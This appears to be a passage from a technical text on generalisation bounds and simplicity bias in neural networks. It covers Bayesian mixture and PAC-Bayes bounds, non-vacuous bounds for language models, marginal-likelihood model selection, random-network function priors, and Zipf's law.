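The first term on the right of the second line is the total loss from predicting with f from the start. The Bayesian machine is a mixture that averages the predictions of many functions. Over the whole sequence, it loses at most log₂ 1/P(f) bits more than f does. This bound holds even when the examples depend on each other, when an adversary chooses their order, and when their true source lies outside the prior's support. It also holds when f gives probabilities instead of definite labels.

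For the perceptron with two inputs, OR has prior probability 1/4, so the bound is 2 bits. Suppose OR is the truth and the inputs arrive in the order 10, 11, 01. The perceptron gives the correct labels probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 2/3, and its losses of 1, 0.42 and 0.58 bits add up to 2. Changing the order can change the individual losses but not their sum. In the order 01, 10, 11, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and the losses are 1, 1 and 0 bits, which also add up to 2.

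If a function that matches every label has prior mass 2⁻²⁰, the machine's total log loss is at most 20 bits. Over 1,000 examples, that averages at most 0.02 bits per example, compared with 1 bit for a predictor that gives each of two labels probability 1/2. If the machine always guesses the more probable of two labels, each wrong guess adds at least one bit to its loss, so it makes at most 20 wrong guesses however long the sequence is.

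With a uniform prior over functions, the bound guarantees nothing better than guessing. Seven switches have 2⁷ = 128 settings, so there are 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of them. Each function has mass 2⁻¹²⁸, which makes the bound 128 bits, or one bit per input. The machine's total loss over all the inputs equals this bound, because each new label is a fair coin toss under this prior, as it was for the lamp.

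### When the exact target has no mass

When the target has prior probability zero, as each exact straight line did, log₂ 1/P(f) is infinite. The solution is again to count the parameter settings that come close. Let V(ε) be the prior mass of all settings whose expected loss is at most ε bits an example above the target's. If we keep only these settings in the integral for P(D), we keep a mass of V(ε), and each setting is expected to lose at most nε bits more than the target on n examples. A mixture never has a higher log loss than the average of its members. The machine's expected excess loss over the target is therefore at most

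nε + log₂ 1/V(ε)

A wide tolerance ε makes the first term large, and a narrow one makes the second term large. The bound holds for every ε, so we can choose the value that minimises their sum.

For example, a machine might have a single parameter θ, the probability that the lamp lights, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. If the lamp is really a fair coin, the target is θ = 1/2, and a setting θ has an expected excess loss of ½ log₂ 1/(4θ(1 − θ)) bits an example, which determines V(ε). For 1,000 examples:

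| Tolerance ε (bits) | Settings within tolerance | V(ε) | nε | log₂ 1/V(ε) | Bound on excess loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.441 to 0.559 | 0.117 | 10 | 3.1 | 13.1 bits |
| 0.001 | 0.481 to 0.519 | 0.037 | 1 | 4.7 | 5.7 bits |
| 0.0001 | 0.494 to 0.506 | 0.012 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 6.5 bits |

The best tolerance is close to 0.0007, which also gives about 5.7 bits. The machine's actual excess loss averages about 3.9 bits, fairly close to the bound. With 100,000 examples, the best tolerance is a hundred times smaller and the bound rises only to about 9 bits, so the bound per example falls from 0.0057 to 0.00009 bits. How fast V(ε) shrinks as ε decreases matters for any such machine, and the learning coefficient in singular learning theory measures this rate.

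### Inputs from a different source

The definition of V(ε) uses an expected loss, so it assumes some distribution of inputs. A classifier trained on photographs of animals outdoors may later have to classify animals indoors, and settings that were close to the target on average over the outdoor photographs may be far from it on indoor ones. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, avoids this problem by requiring closeness at every input.

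Bushnaq considers functions that give a probability to each of two labels, with a uniform prior over a cube in parameter space. Take any reference setting w\*. C(w\*, ε) is log₂ of 1 divided by the prior mass of the settings whose log-probabilities differ from those of w\* by at most ε bits, for both labels and for every input in the allowed domain. For any inputs x₁ to x_N from that domain,

expected total loss of the machine ≤ expected total loss of w\* + Nε + C(w\*, ε)

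The expectation is over the labels, which a probabilistic rule produces from the inputs. The proof keeps only the settings close to w\* in the integral for the marginal likelihood. Whatever the inputs, each of these settings gives the observed labels at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w\* gives them. The proof therefore works for a finite number of examples and doesn't require independent inputs or a fixed input distribution. Bushnaq uses a uniform prior for convenience and notes that the argument also works for others, such as Gaussian priors. He gives the same kind of proof for Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian mixture over computer programs, with program length in place of C.

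Requiring closeness at every input reduces the prior mass that counts as near w\*. Consider a single logistic unit, which outputs 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). If x can be arbitrarily large, any change in w changes the log-probability at some inputs by an arbitrarily large amount, so no other setting is close to w\* and C is infinite. Restricting x to a bounded range makes C finite. Bushnaq similarly suggests leaving out inputs the machine will never receive, such as images above a certain brightness. He leaves open how to estimate C for real networks.

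The bound also limits only the total loss. Suppose C is 1,000 bits, and the machine sees 10,000 outdoor photographs followed by 100 indoor ones. Even if we ignore the Nε term, the bound allows all the excess loss to fall on the indoor photographs, at 10 bits each. It becomes informative about indoor photographs only when there are more of them than C, here 1,000. The bound also requires the machine to keep updating on the labels it receives, so it does not cover a network whose weights stay fixed after training.

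### What independent sampling adds

We can bound the error on fresh inputs if they and the training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Let U be the set of functions that match all m training labels, and let R be a function's true risk. When the labels have no noise, the prior mass P(U) is the marginal likelihood.

The chance that a function with a true risk of R or more matches all m labels is again at most (1 − R)ᵐ, so the total prior mass of such functions that match them all is at most (1 − R)ᵐ on average. By Markov's inequality, this mass exceeds (1 − R)ᵐ/δ with probability at most δ. Dividing this bound by P(U) limits these functions' share of the posterior. With 1,000 examples, P(U) = 2⁻²⁰ and δ = 0.05, functions with a risk of 3% or more have at most about a millionth of the posterior.

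PAC-Bayes theory ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") gives a sharper statement of this kind. Valle Pérez and colleagues use the following form for a learner that fits its training data and picks a function f from U with its posterior probability. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the expected risk R of that function satisfies

−ln(1 − R) ≤ [ln 1/P(U) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

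In the general theorem, the first term on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the learner's distribution over functions is from the prior. For the posterior over U, the probability of each function in U is its prior probability divided by P(U), so the divergence is exactly ln(1/P(U)). With the same numbers as before, the expected risk is at most 2.4%.

The mixture bound compares the machine with a target that nobody knows in advance, but P(U) depends only on the prior and the training set. If the machine can compute the target, then the target belongs to U, so P(U) is at least the target's prior probability and often far larger. Under a uniform prior with m distinct inputs and two labels, P(U) is 2⁻ᵐ and the bound on R is slightly above one half, which is no better than guessing.

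### Measured tightness

In 2018 Valle Pérez and colleagues compared this bound with the test error of networks trained on 10,000 images from each of three datasets. They split the ten classes into two groups of five, so guessing has an error of 0.5. They estimated P(U) with a Gaussian process that approximates the network's function prior, and assumed that SGD finds each function with roughly its posterior probability.

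| Dataset | Convolutional network: error | Bound | Fully connected network: error | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.023 | 0.134 | 0.031 | 0.169 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.071 | 0.175 | 0.070 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.320 | 0.485 | 0.341 | 0.518 |

The bound is nearly six times the test error on MNIST and about one and a half times the test error on CIFAR-10, where the bound is close to the error rate of random guessing. It ranks the three datasets correctly by test error, and it rose with the test error as Valle Pérez and colleagues randomised more of the training labels. A bound based on the number of parameters could not have risen in this way. For the convolutional network on MNIST, the bound implies a P(U) of roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰, compared with about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ under a uniform prior.

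Researchers call a bound non-vacuous if it is better than guessing. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed the first non-vacuous bound for a network with more parameters than training examples. It applied to a three-layer network with random weights, trained on MNIST. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that many later bounds also apply only to an altered model. For example, a bound for the language model LLaMA 2 covers a version with each weight rounded to 2 bits, and may not hold for the original.

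### Bounds for language models

For language models, researchers usually replace the function prior with a code. A trained model h whose description takes L(h) bits gets prior mass 2^(−L(h)). These masses sum to at most 1 because no description in the code is the beginning of another. A shorter description gives a tighter bound on prediction error, and the learner need not be Bayesian.

The text a model trains on is not a set of independent examples. Whole documents are closer to independent, but Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) note in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Document-level bounds required compressing models by a factor of more than 100, which ruined their performance. The researchers therefore work with tokens, the word pieces that a model predicts one at a time. Their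 guarantee applies when each next token is redrawn and the training contexts stay fixed, so it is weaker than a guarantee of good predictions on new documents.

Their bound on the gap between expected loss and training loss depends mainly on C, the description length in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) divided by the number of training tokens. The largest term is C times the loss of a random guess. Further terms depend on the square root of C and on the loss added by rounding the weights. In a typical case, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 training tokens per parameter and weights rounded to 3 bits, C is about 1/9 and the gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound guarantees an expected loss of at most about 3.8 nats. This is almost twice the training loss but well below the 10.8 nats of a random guess.

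A code that uses 3 bits for every weight gives the same mass to every setting of the rounded weights, regardless of how many settings compute the same function. It therefore leaves out most of what the parameter-function map contributes. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, encode the training process instead of the final weights. A student model draws candidate training samples from its own current distribution, using random numbers that can be reproduced from a seed. A teacher model, usually trained on real data, accepts one candidate, and the student trains on it. The code records only which candidate the teacher accepted. The expected length of this record is close to the KL divergence between the two models, so it takes few bits when they have similar distributions. Anyone with the code can rebuild the student without the teacher.

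For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, the code needs about 1 bit per parameter. On Finzi and colleagues' illustrative numbers, and with no loss from rounding, this would reduce the gap from 1.8 to about 0.7 nats. Qiu and colleagues report the tightest bounds so far for models with billions of parameters. Their bounds are tighter than those 4-bit rounding would give even if it did no damage to the model. They also tighten with scale, because the code length grows more slowly than the number of parameters. With the data fixed at 2 billion tokens, larger models still had better bounds and lower test loss. When the models trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass. After that, the growing code length raised the bound more than the falling training loss lowered it.

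These guarantees apply to the student, which imitates the teacher and is not trained conventionally. The code never gets shorter when the student loses information it had learned. Finding the accepted candidates could take exponential time, but the bound only requires that a code of that length exists.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bound on a dictionary of features instead of the parameter count. For Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits per token, compared with 17.97 for guessing and a measured loss of 6.43. For the smaller GPT-2 Small, the bound is 14.84, compared with 15.62 for guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound for GPT-2 Small is worse than guessing. The bounds are more than twice the measured losses, so these results show that generalisation is compatible with the theory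 more than they predict the actual loss.

### Marginal likelihood can rank models wrongly

A higher marginal likelihood gives a better PAC-Bayes bound, but Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that comparing machines by marginal likelihood is not the same as comparing how well they generalise. The marginal likelihood measures how well the prior predicts the training data, while test error depends on the posterior.

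The total log loss weights every prediction equally, including the first ones, which the machine makes with almost no data. Suppose a machine is learning the mean of a normal distribution, and its prior for the mean is already very wide. Making the prior ten times wider lowers the log marginal likelihood by about 2.3 nats but hardly changes the predictions after a few observations.

Lotfi and colleagues also constructed a case in which the marginal likelihood ranks two models wrongly. They generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies. One model had all nine frequencies and the other had only the first three, and every coefficient had a standard normal prior. The nine-frequency model fitted the true curve much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the smaller model. On average, the nine-frequency model predicted the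 next point better after seeing about 50 points, but the smaller model had the higher marginal likelihood until there were 297 points. A third model had nine frequencies and a prior that gave higher frequencies smaller coefficients, as in the process that generated the data. It predicted well with both few and many points, so flexibility did not cause the first nine-frequency model's weaker predictions from few points.

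Lotfi and colleagues then compared 25 convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-100, using a common approximation to the marginal likelihood. With a narrow prior on the weights, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to have higher test accuracy. Wider priors made the correlation negative but had little effect on accuracy. The approximation could explain part of this reversal, because it penalises the number of parameters even when the functions are simple. Tuning a separate prior width for each layer made the correlation positive again, but they see no general rule for how many widths to tune. The approximation cannot explain their results with waves, because those experiments used exact marginal likelihoods.

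Lotfi and colleagues propose the conditional marginal likelihood instead, which scores the machine only on its predictions for the rest of the training data after it has learned from part of it. For the waves, conditioning on 84 of the 100 points reversed the ranking in favour of the nine-frequency model. For the networks, the new measure correlated positively with test accuracy under both narrow and wide priors, though the largest convolutional networks didn't fit the trend because they were overconfident. They accept that the method resembles cross-validation and that anyone who optimises it heavily can still overfit.

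This is consistent with the PAC-Bayes theorem, because a low marginal likelihood gives only a loose upper limit on the error, and a machine can do much better than that limit. A high marginal likelihood gives a guarantee only if the designer fixed the prior before looking at the data. Otherwise, the designer could concentrate the prior on a function that memorises the training labels. The marginal likelihood would then be near 1, but the function might fail on all other inputs. Comparing k priors fixed in advance adds only ln k to the penalty, but tuning a prior continuously to fit the data removes the guarantee.

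### How much mass the target needs

All of these bounds are informative only if the prior gives enough mass to the target or to functions close to it. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example using the whole numbers from 0 to 18, where arithmetic wraps round after 18. The functions x and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 agree at 4, 8 and 11, but at 0 the first equals 0 and the second equals 9. The first belongs to the class of 361 functions of the form ax + b, and the second to the class of 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. A machine with a uniform prior over either class loses at most log₂ 361, or about 8.5 bits, if that class contains the truth, but has no guarantee if the truth is in the other class. The mathematics is the same for both classes and gives no reason to start with one instead of the other.

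The same requirement applies to the choice of a prompt for a language model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explains that because there are so many possible prompts, PAC-Bayes bounds with uninformative priors can be vacuous, especially with few examples. If all prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 are equally probable under the prior, and a prompt is right on all 200 training examples, the bound guarantees only that its error is at most 68%. A prior that favours useful prompts can give a tighter bound.

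The prior mass P(U) needed to guarantee a low error can be very small. To guarantee an expected error below 5% after 10,000 examples with two possible labels, P(U) must be at least about 10⁻²¹⁷, which is still far more than the 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ that a uniform prior gives each labelling. The probabilities of all labellings of the same inputs add up to 1, so no prior can give 10⁻²¹⁷ or more to over 10²¹⁷ of the 10³⁰¹⁰ possible labellings, and the machine has no such guarantee for the rest.

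## Which functions randomly drawn neural networks compute

Researchers can randomly draw the weights of a small neural network many times and count how often each function appears, to find out which functions have enough prior mass for the bounds on prediction error to be useful.

### Sampling functions of seven switches

In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled functions by drawing a network's parameters at random, using a network small enough for individual functions to turn up repeatedly. It had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs each and one binary output, with 2,001 parameters in total. They checked that the network could compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They drew the parameters from normal and uniform distributions of several widths, ten billion times for one distribution and ten million times for the others.

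If all functions were equally probable, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and the chance of seeing any function twice in ten billion draws would be around 10⁻¹⁹. In the experiment, some functions appeared many times, and the frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as the sample size allowed. The choice of parameter distribution had very little effect on the overall curve.

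The frequent functions were simple by a measure based on compression. The researchers wrote each function as a string of 128 bits, its labels for the inputs 0000000 to 1111111 in numerical order. The Lempel–Ziv method reads the string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending each word as soon as it no longer copies something earlier. The complexity is log₂ 128 = 7 times the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. The function whose label follows the last switch gives the string 0101…01, which splits into 0, 1 and one long copy, so its complexity is 21. Constant functions have a complexity of 7 by definition.

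In a sample of 100 million draws, every high-probability function had low complexity, and the highest probability at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. The plots leave out functions that appeared only once, because their true probability could be far lower than one in 100 million.

For a larger test, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for a four-layer convolutional network 250 times and recorded how it labelled 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. They used a Gaussian process to estimate the probability of each labelling. They measured each labelling's complexity by its critical sample ratio, the share of inputs that have a differently labelled input close by. Labellings with a lower ratio had higher probabilities.

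### Why a large share of parameter space implies a short description

The researchers expected this pattern because of a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis published in 2018 for input–output maps in general. The bound depends on the Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the function's labels.

Suppose the computer stores each parameter with finite precision. Given a description of the map and the parameter prior, a program can run through every setting, add up P(f) for every function, and assign each function a codeword, with shorter codewords for more probable functions. A standard code needs at most log₂ 1/P(f) + 1 bits for f, so a function with probability 1/1,024 gets a codeword of at most 11 bits. This codeword, the description of the map and the instructions for decoding together make a complete description of f, and the shortest program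 for f cannot be longer than that:

K(f) ≤ log₂ 1/P(f) + K(M) + constant

Here K(M) is the length of the shortest description of the map and the prior. Rearranged, this becomes

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + K(M) + constant)

If the map M is simple, meaning its Kolmogorov complexity K(M) is small, a function f that needs a long description can have only a small share P(f) of the prior. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so researchers replace it with a computable stand-in such as the Lempel–Ziv measure and use the bound P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b), where the constants a and b depend on the map but not on the function.

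Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that a neural network's parameter-function map meets the condition of being simple. The map can be described by the instructions "read the list of parameters, put them into this architecture and evaluate it on every input". The length of these instructions grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs n, whereas a typical Boolean function of n inputs takes about 2ⁿ bits to describe. Making the network wider barely lengthens the instructions, so the bound hardly depends on the number of parameters.

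### What the bound leaves open

The strict version of the bound is weak for functions of seven switches, because none of them needs much more than 128 bits to describe, and a program that describes a ReLU network, runs through its settings and builds the code would probably be longer than that. Mingard and colleagues note that the proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only functions that are complex enough. Nobody fully understands why the bound works so well for small systems and compression-based measures of complexity.

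Even where the bound holds, it is only an upper limit. Consider a machine with 128 standard normal parameters, one for each setting of the seven switches, which outputs 1 wherever the corresponding parameter is positive. This map has a short description, so the bound applies. But the machine gives every function, including the constant ones, a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, so it cannot generalise. The argument shows that any strong bias of a simple map must be towards simple functions, but, as Mingard and colleagues point out, it does not explain why a map is biased.

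The parameter-function map of a polynomial fit also has a short description, so the upper bound does not explain why neural networks should come closer to it than polynomial fits do, or why they should leave fewer useful simple functions with almost no probability. Dingle and colleagues also derived statistical lower bounds, which show that a random draw will usually produce a function whose probability is close to the upper bound. This result does not rule out simple functions with almost no probability, because random draws almost never produce them.

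### How a perceptron divides its mass

Explaining why a bias exists requires analysing a particular parameter-function map. Mingard and colleagues did this in 2019 for the perceptron without an offset, whose two-input case appeared earlier. They proved that if the weight distribution is symmetric under changes of sign, a perceptron with n binary inputs assigns label 1 to exactly t of the 2ⁿ possible input vectors with probability 2⁻ⁿ, for every t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

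To see why, suppose the sizes of the weights are drawn first and their signs afterwards, so that all 2ⁿ patterns of signs are equally probable. Let N be the set of switches with negative weights, and let c be the total size of those weights. For any input, let S be the set containing the positive-weight switches that are on and the negative-weight switches that are off. The weighted sum for that input is positive exactly when the sizes of the weights in S add up to more than c. The 2ⁿ inputs produce each of the 2ⁿ possible sets of switches once, so the number of inputs labelled 1 is the number of sets with a larger total than N. Since two sets almost never have the same total, each choice of N gives a different number, and every number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 occurs once. With weights of sizes 1, 2 and 4, for example, three plus signs give seven inputs labelled 1, a minus sign on only the smallest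 weight gives six, and three minus signs give none.

For seven switches, each count has probability 1/128, so the perceptron has about a 26% chance of a count of 32 or less. Under a uniform prior over functions, the counts would cluster around 64, and that chance would be below one in 100 million. Only one function labels no input 1, so that function has probability 1/128. The perceptron can compute seven functions that label exactly one input 1, and their probabilities add up to 1/128. A great many functions share the 1/128 for a count of 64. Mingard and colleagues call this a bias towards low entropy, where entropy measures how evenly a function divides the inputs between the two labels.

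Functions that label the same number of inputs 1 also differ in probability. Among those that label 64 inputs 1, the seven most probable are the ones that follow a single switch. These differences depend on the shape of the weight distribution, and uniformly distributed weights favour the simple functions less than normally distributed weights do. The researchers suggest that complex functions are less probable because the weights that produce them must typically satisfy more inequalities, which usually leave a smaller region of weights.

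Adding an offset with a wide distribution moves mass to the constant functions, because a large offset outweighs all the inputs. Adding ReLU layers has a similar effect. Mingard and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks without offsets, one more ReLU layer never raises the average entropy, whatever the set of inputs. With offsets, the result holds if they vary enough or the network is deep enough. In very deep networks, the two constant functions take almost all the mass. (The researchers found one exception to the low-entropy bias. If −1 and 1 encode the inputs, a perceptron without an offset gives opposite labels to opposite inputs, so it labels half of them 1. A few added layers largely removed this effect.)

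Valle Pérez and colleagues found that adding two hidden layers to a perceptron made complex functions more common, because the network could compute more of them. Increasing the depth from two hidden layers to eight hardly widened the range of functions, but it shifted probability towards simpler ones.

### Labels that survive changes to the input

Low entropy cannot be the only property that random networks favour, because a function that depends on a single input bit has the highest possible entropy. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) proved in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* that random networks also tend to give similar inputs the same label. They considered very wide ReLU networks that have normally distributed weights and classify strings of n bits, for large n. From any given string, the nearest string with a different label is on average at least √(n/(2π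 ln n)) bit flips away. The number of random bit flips needed to change the label grows in proportion to n.

For strings of 1,000 bits, the first result gives a distance of at least 4.8. In simulations of networks with two hidden layers, the number of random flips is about a third of the string's length, or 330 for 1,000 bits. For a classifier drawn uniformly from all possible functions, the distance is one and the number of random flips is two.

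De Palma and colleagues give a rough argument for the second result. Before the threshold turns it into a label, the network's output is a number whose variance across random draws of the weights is Q. Flipping one bit changes this number by a random amount with variance at most about 4Q/n. If the changes from successive flips were independent, their total variance after h flips would be at most about 4hQ/n, which reaches Q only when h is n/4. Moving the output by its typical distance from zero therefore takes at least about n/4 random flips, though far fewer if the bits are chosen to change the output most.

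The proofs treat the network as a Gaussian process, which is exact only at infinite width, though the simulations matched their results. With other activation functions, the distances grow with n in the same way, but the constant multiplying this growth can become exponentially small as the number of layers increases.

The result shows that random networks rarely compute some simple functions, such as parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of bits are on. A very short program computes parity, but flipping any single bit changes its output. De Palma and colleagues conclude that its probability is exponentially small in n.

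### Small networks inside large ones

Another source of bias is that a wide network can reproduce a narrow one in many ways. Suppose a network has 20 binary inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, and each weight and offset takes one of 16 equally probable values, including zero. It has 2,201 parameters, so any particular setting has a probability of 2⁻⁸⁸⁰⁴. If a network with two hidden units computes f, the wide network also computes f whenever 45 of its parameters have the right values and the outgoing weights of the other 98 units are zero. The other parameters of those 98 units can take any values. P(f) is therefore at least 16⁻¹⁴³, or 2⁻⁵⁷².

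A uniform prior over functions of 20 bits would give f a probability of 2^−1,048,576. By the mixture bound, the wide network's total log loss under exact Bayesian learning is at most 572 bits above that of f. A function that needs all 100 units gains no probability this way, because no unit is spare. Buzaglo and colleagues made a similar argument in 2024, in which a large share of a wide network's parameter space computes the same functions as much narrower networks.

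Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, describes a network in which every setting of the parameters can be read as a logical formula. Each incoming weight of a hidden unit is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The unit is active when all input switches with weight 1 are on and all those with weight −1 are off, but a unit whose incoming weights are all zero has no effect. The output is 1 if at least one hidden unit is active, and it is then reversed with probability 1/2.

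Each hidden unit thus corresponds to a list of conditions joined by AND, and the output joins these lists by OR. Logicians call such a formula a disjunctive normal form. The smallest number of non-zero incoming weights the network needs to compute f equals the length of the shortest such formula for f, measured by how many times the formula mentions a switch.

With three switches and four hidden units, the settings are few enough to count exactly. Only the first four functions below fit the six lamp readings.

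| Function | Length of shortest formula | P(f) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lamp follows the first switch | 1 | 1.12% |
| First switch on, and either the second off or the third on | 3 | 0.48% |
| First switch on, and either the second on or the third off | 3 | 0.48% |
| First switch on, and the other two in the same position | 5 | 0.16% |
| An odd number of switches on (parity) | 12 | 0.0045% |

A uniform prior would give each function 0.39%. After the six readings, the first function has half the posterior probability, and the predicted probability of light at 101 is 72%, compared with 50% under the uniform prior.

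Parity has so little probability mass because most extra hidden units would stop a network from computing it. Only five of the 27 possible sets of incoming weights for a hidden unit are compatible with parity, while ten are compatible with following the first switch.

Mingard drew the weights of the four-switch version 100 million times, and the draws produced all but 631 of the 65,536 functions. The constant functions were the most frequent. Parity functions were less probable than other functions with formulas of the same length, so even a complexity measure derived from the network's structure does not fully determine P(f).

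### Power-law priors

In the experiment with seven switches, Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by probability and found that the function of rank r had a probability close to 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), or about 1.1% divided by r. This is a form of Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank, and it has no adjustable constants. If the formula holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can test it over at most the first ten of those orders.

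The law fits the complexity bound. If there are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K and each has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, then their ranks are also around 2ᴷ, and rank times probability is roughly constant.

Mingard's thesis reports nearly the same curve of probability against rank for fully connected, convolutional, residual, transformer and graph networks, and for a kernel method that is not a neural network. The architectures ranked the functions differently. The thesis lists this joint work as unpublished. For each machine, the researchers drew 100 million labellings of 20 or 100 inputs. With 20 inputs, which have 1,048,576 possible labellings, Zipf's law held except at the first few and very last ranks. With 100 inputs, the draws covered only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings. The researchers therefore calculated the constant that Zipf's law needs for all the probabilities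 to add up to 1, and it matched the part of the curve they could see. If probability fell as 1/r^1.1 instead of 1/r, where r is the rank, that constant would be about seven times larger.

Zipf's law can arise without a neural network. Suppose p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each of 20 inputs is then labelled 1 with probability p, as with the coloured balls in the urn. Each constant labelling has a probability of 4.8%, and each labelling with ten ones has a probability of 0.000026%. The probability falls by a factor of nearly 185,000, but rank times probability stays between 0.007 and 0.27. If p were fixed at 1/2, all labellings would be equally probable.

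*Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* (2013) shows that hidden variables like p generically produce such curves when they vary. *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (2014) also shows that the distributions for single values of the hidden variable deviate strongly from the law, while their mixture follows it. Mingard argues that a few shared directions of variation in the outputs play the same role in wide networks.

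A learner with the prior in this example would learn only what share of the labels are ones, because the prior ignores the inputs. Zipf's law is therefore not sufficient for good learning, as Mingard also concludes from a similar model. Ridout, Nemenman and colleagues, however, conclude in *Bounds on learning with power-law priors* that only Zipfian priors allow successful learning by machines flexible enough to express any function on the training data. The thesis, which draws on the same collaboration, gives the proofs and more cautiously describes such a prior as something that "may be necessary".

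The proofs assume that the prior probability of a function is proportional to 1/r^α, where r is its rank. If α is below 1, a Bayesian learner that trains on a fixed share of the inputs has a test error that stays above a positive lower bound however many inputs there are, even if the ranking orders functions by similarity to the target. When half the inputs are used for training and the labels have no noise, the thesis's formula gives a bound of 29% for α = 0.5, just under 10% for α = 0.75 and 0.2% for α = 0.9. By this bound, a slight departure from Zipf's law (α = 1) need not raise the test error much.

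If α is above 1, the few most probable functions have so much of the prior probability that the learner may fail to fit the training data. Mingard proves this for learners that allow for some wrong labels. For exponentially many target functions, their training error exceeds the assumed rate of wrong labels.

The necessity claim does not cover machines that can compute only a small share of all functions. The threshold functions of 20 switches, for example, could be learned from relatively few examples even under a uniform prior. The thesis notes that cutting off a power law at a low rank makes the lower limit on test error small, but the machine may then be unable to fit the data at all.

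### Which kind of simplicity

Researchers have described the functions favoured by random networks as compressible, unbalanced (giving one label to more inputs than the other), expressible as short formulas and insensitive to changes in the input. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that these properties correlate with one another and with P(f), but an individual function can have some of them without the others. The functions below all have seven switches as inputs, and a short program can compute each one.

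| Function | Entropy (bits) | Length of shortest formula | Single flips that change the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 only when all switches are on | 0.07 | 7 | 1.6% |
| Follows the last switch | 1 | 1 | 14% |
| Parity | 1 | 448 | 100% |

Entropy does not distinguish parity from the function that follows the last switch, and program length hardly does. Formula length and sensitivity to flips do distinguish them, and both fit the evidence that random networks give parity very little probability. Another weakness of the Lempel–Ziv measure is that it depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, so renaming the switches can change a function's Lempel–Ziv complexity even though it leaves P(f) unchanged in a fully connected network with independent, identically distributed weights.

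Circuit size, the number of elementary operations needed to compute a function, depends on which circuits are allowed. Six XOR gates in a row compute the parity of seven switches, but a formula made of ANDs joined by a single layer of ORs must refer to the switches 448 times. In Mingard's network, which has this two-layer form, the shortest formula corresponds to the smallest weights. Arthur Jacot has similarly linked a norm of a residual network's parameters to the size of the circuit needed to approximate the function.

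Such results describe the setting with the smallest weights that computes a function, whereas P(f) is the total prior probability of all the settings that compute it. A function can have a setting with small weights and still have little prior mass, if few other settings compute it. The two quantities can therefore rank functions differently, and a training method that penalises large weights may favour different functions than random sampling does.

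## Whether a bias towards simple functions explains good generalisation

Networks with random weights give more prior mass to functions that are simple by several measures. Many accounts of deep learning use this finding to explain generalisation, in an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

- The function prior favours simple functions over complex ones that fit the same data.
- The functions that people want networks to learn are simple in the same sense.
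- The learner therefore gives most of its posterior to functions close to the target, and predicts well.

The conclusion follows from the premises if "simple" means "has a lot of prior mass" in both, because the mixture bound then limits the total loss. The experiments with small Boolean networks support the first premise, which is about the learner, whereas the second is about the world.

### The premise about the world

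A small change to Mingard's network for three switches shows that no theorem about a learner can supply the second premise. Suppose an extra step flips the network's output whenever an odd number of switches are on. The prior over parameters stays the same, but each parameter setting now computes its old function with those outputs flipped. Settings that computed "always 0" now compute parity, which is 1 exactly when an odd number of switches are on. Parity therefore gets the prior probability that the original network gave to "always 0", one of its two most probable functions.

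After the six lamp readings, the original network gives a 72% probability that the lamp lights at 101, and the altered network gives 47%. If the lamp follows the first switch, the original predicts better. If the lamp instead lit whenever an odd number of switches were on, the altered network would learn this as quickly as the original learns that a lamp never lights.

Classical measures of capacity do not distinguish between such machines. Ebtekar and colleagues show that combining every function in a class with one fixed function in this way leaves the VC dimension unchanged. PAC-Bayes bounds on the gap between training error and true risk also stay the same if the prior and the posterior undergo the same invertible transformation.

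Kolmogorov complexity does not help much here either. A short program computes parity, so the flip adds at most a small constant to the length of any function's shortest program. For functions of three switches, that constant is larger than the differences in length that matter.

Skalse thinks that networks generalise because they favour functions of low complexity. He accepts that this explanation assumes real problems come from functions of low Kolmogorov complexity more often than from complex ones, and says that mathematics cannot establish that assumption. He also expects the networks' prior to correlate with Kolmogorov complexity only for typical problems, since an exact match would be uncomputable.

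### Simple classes and simple functions

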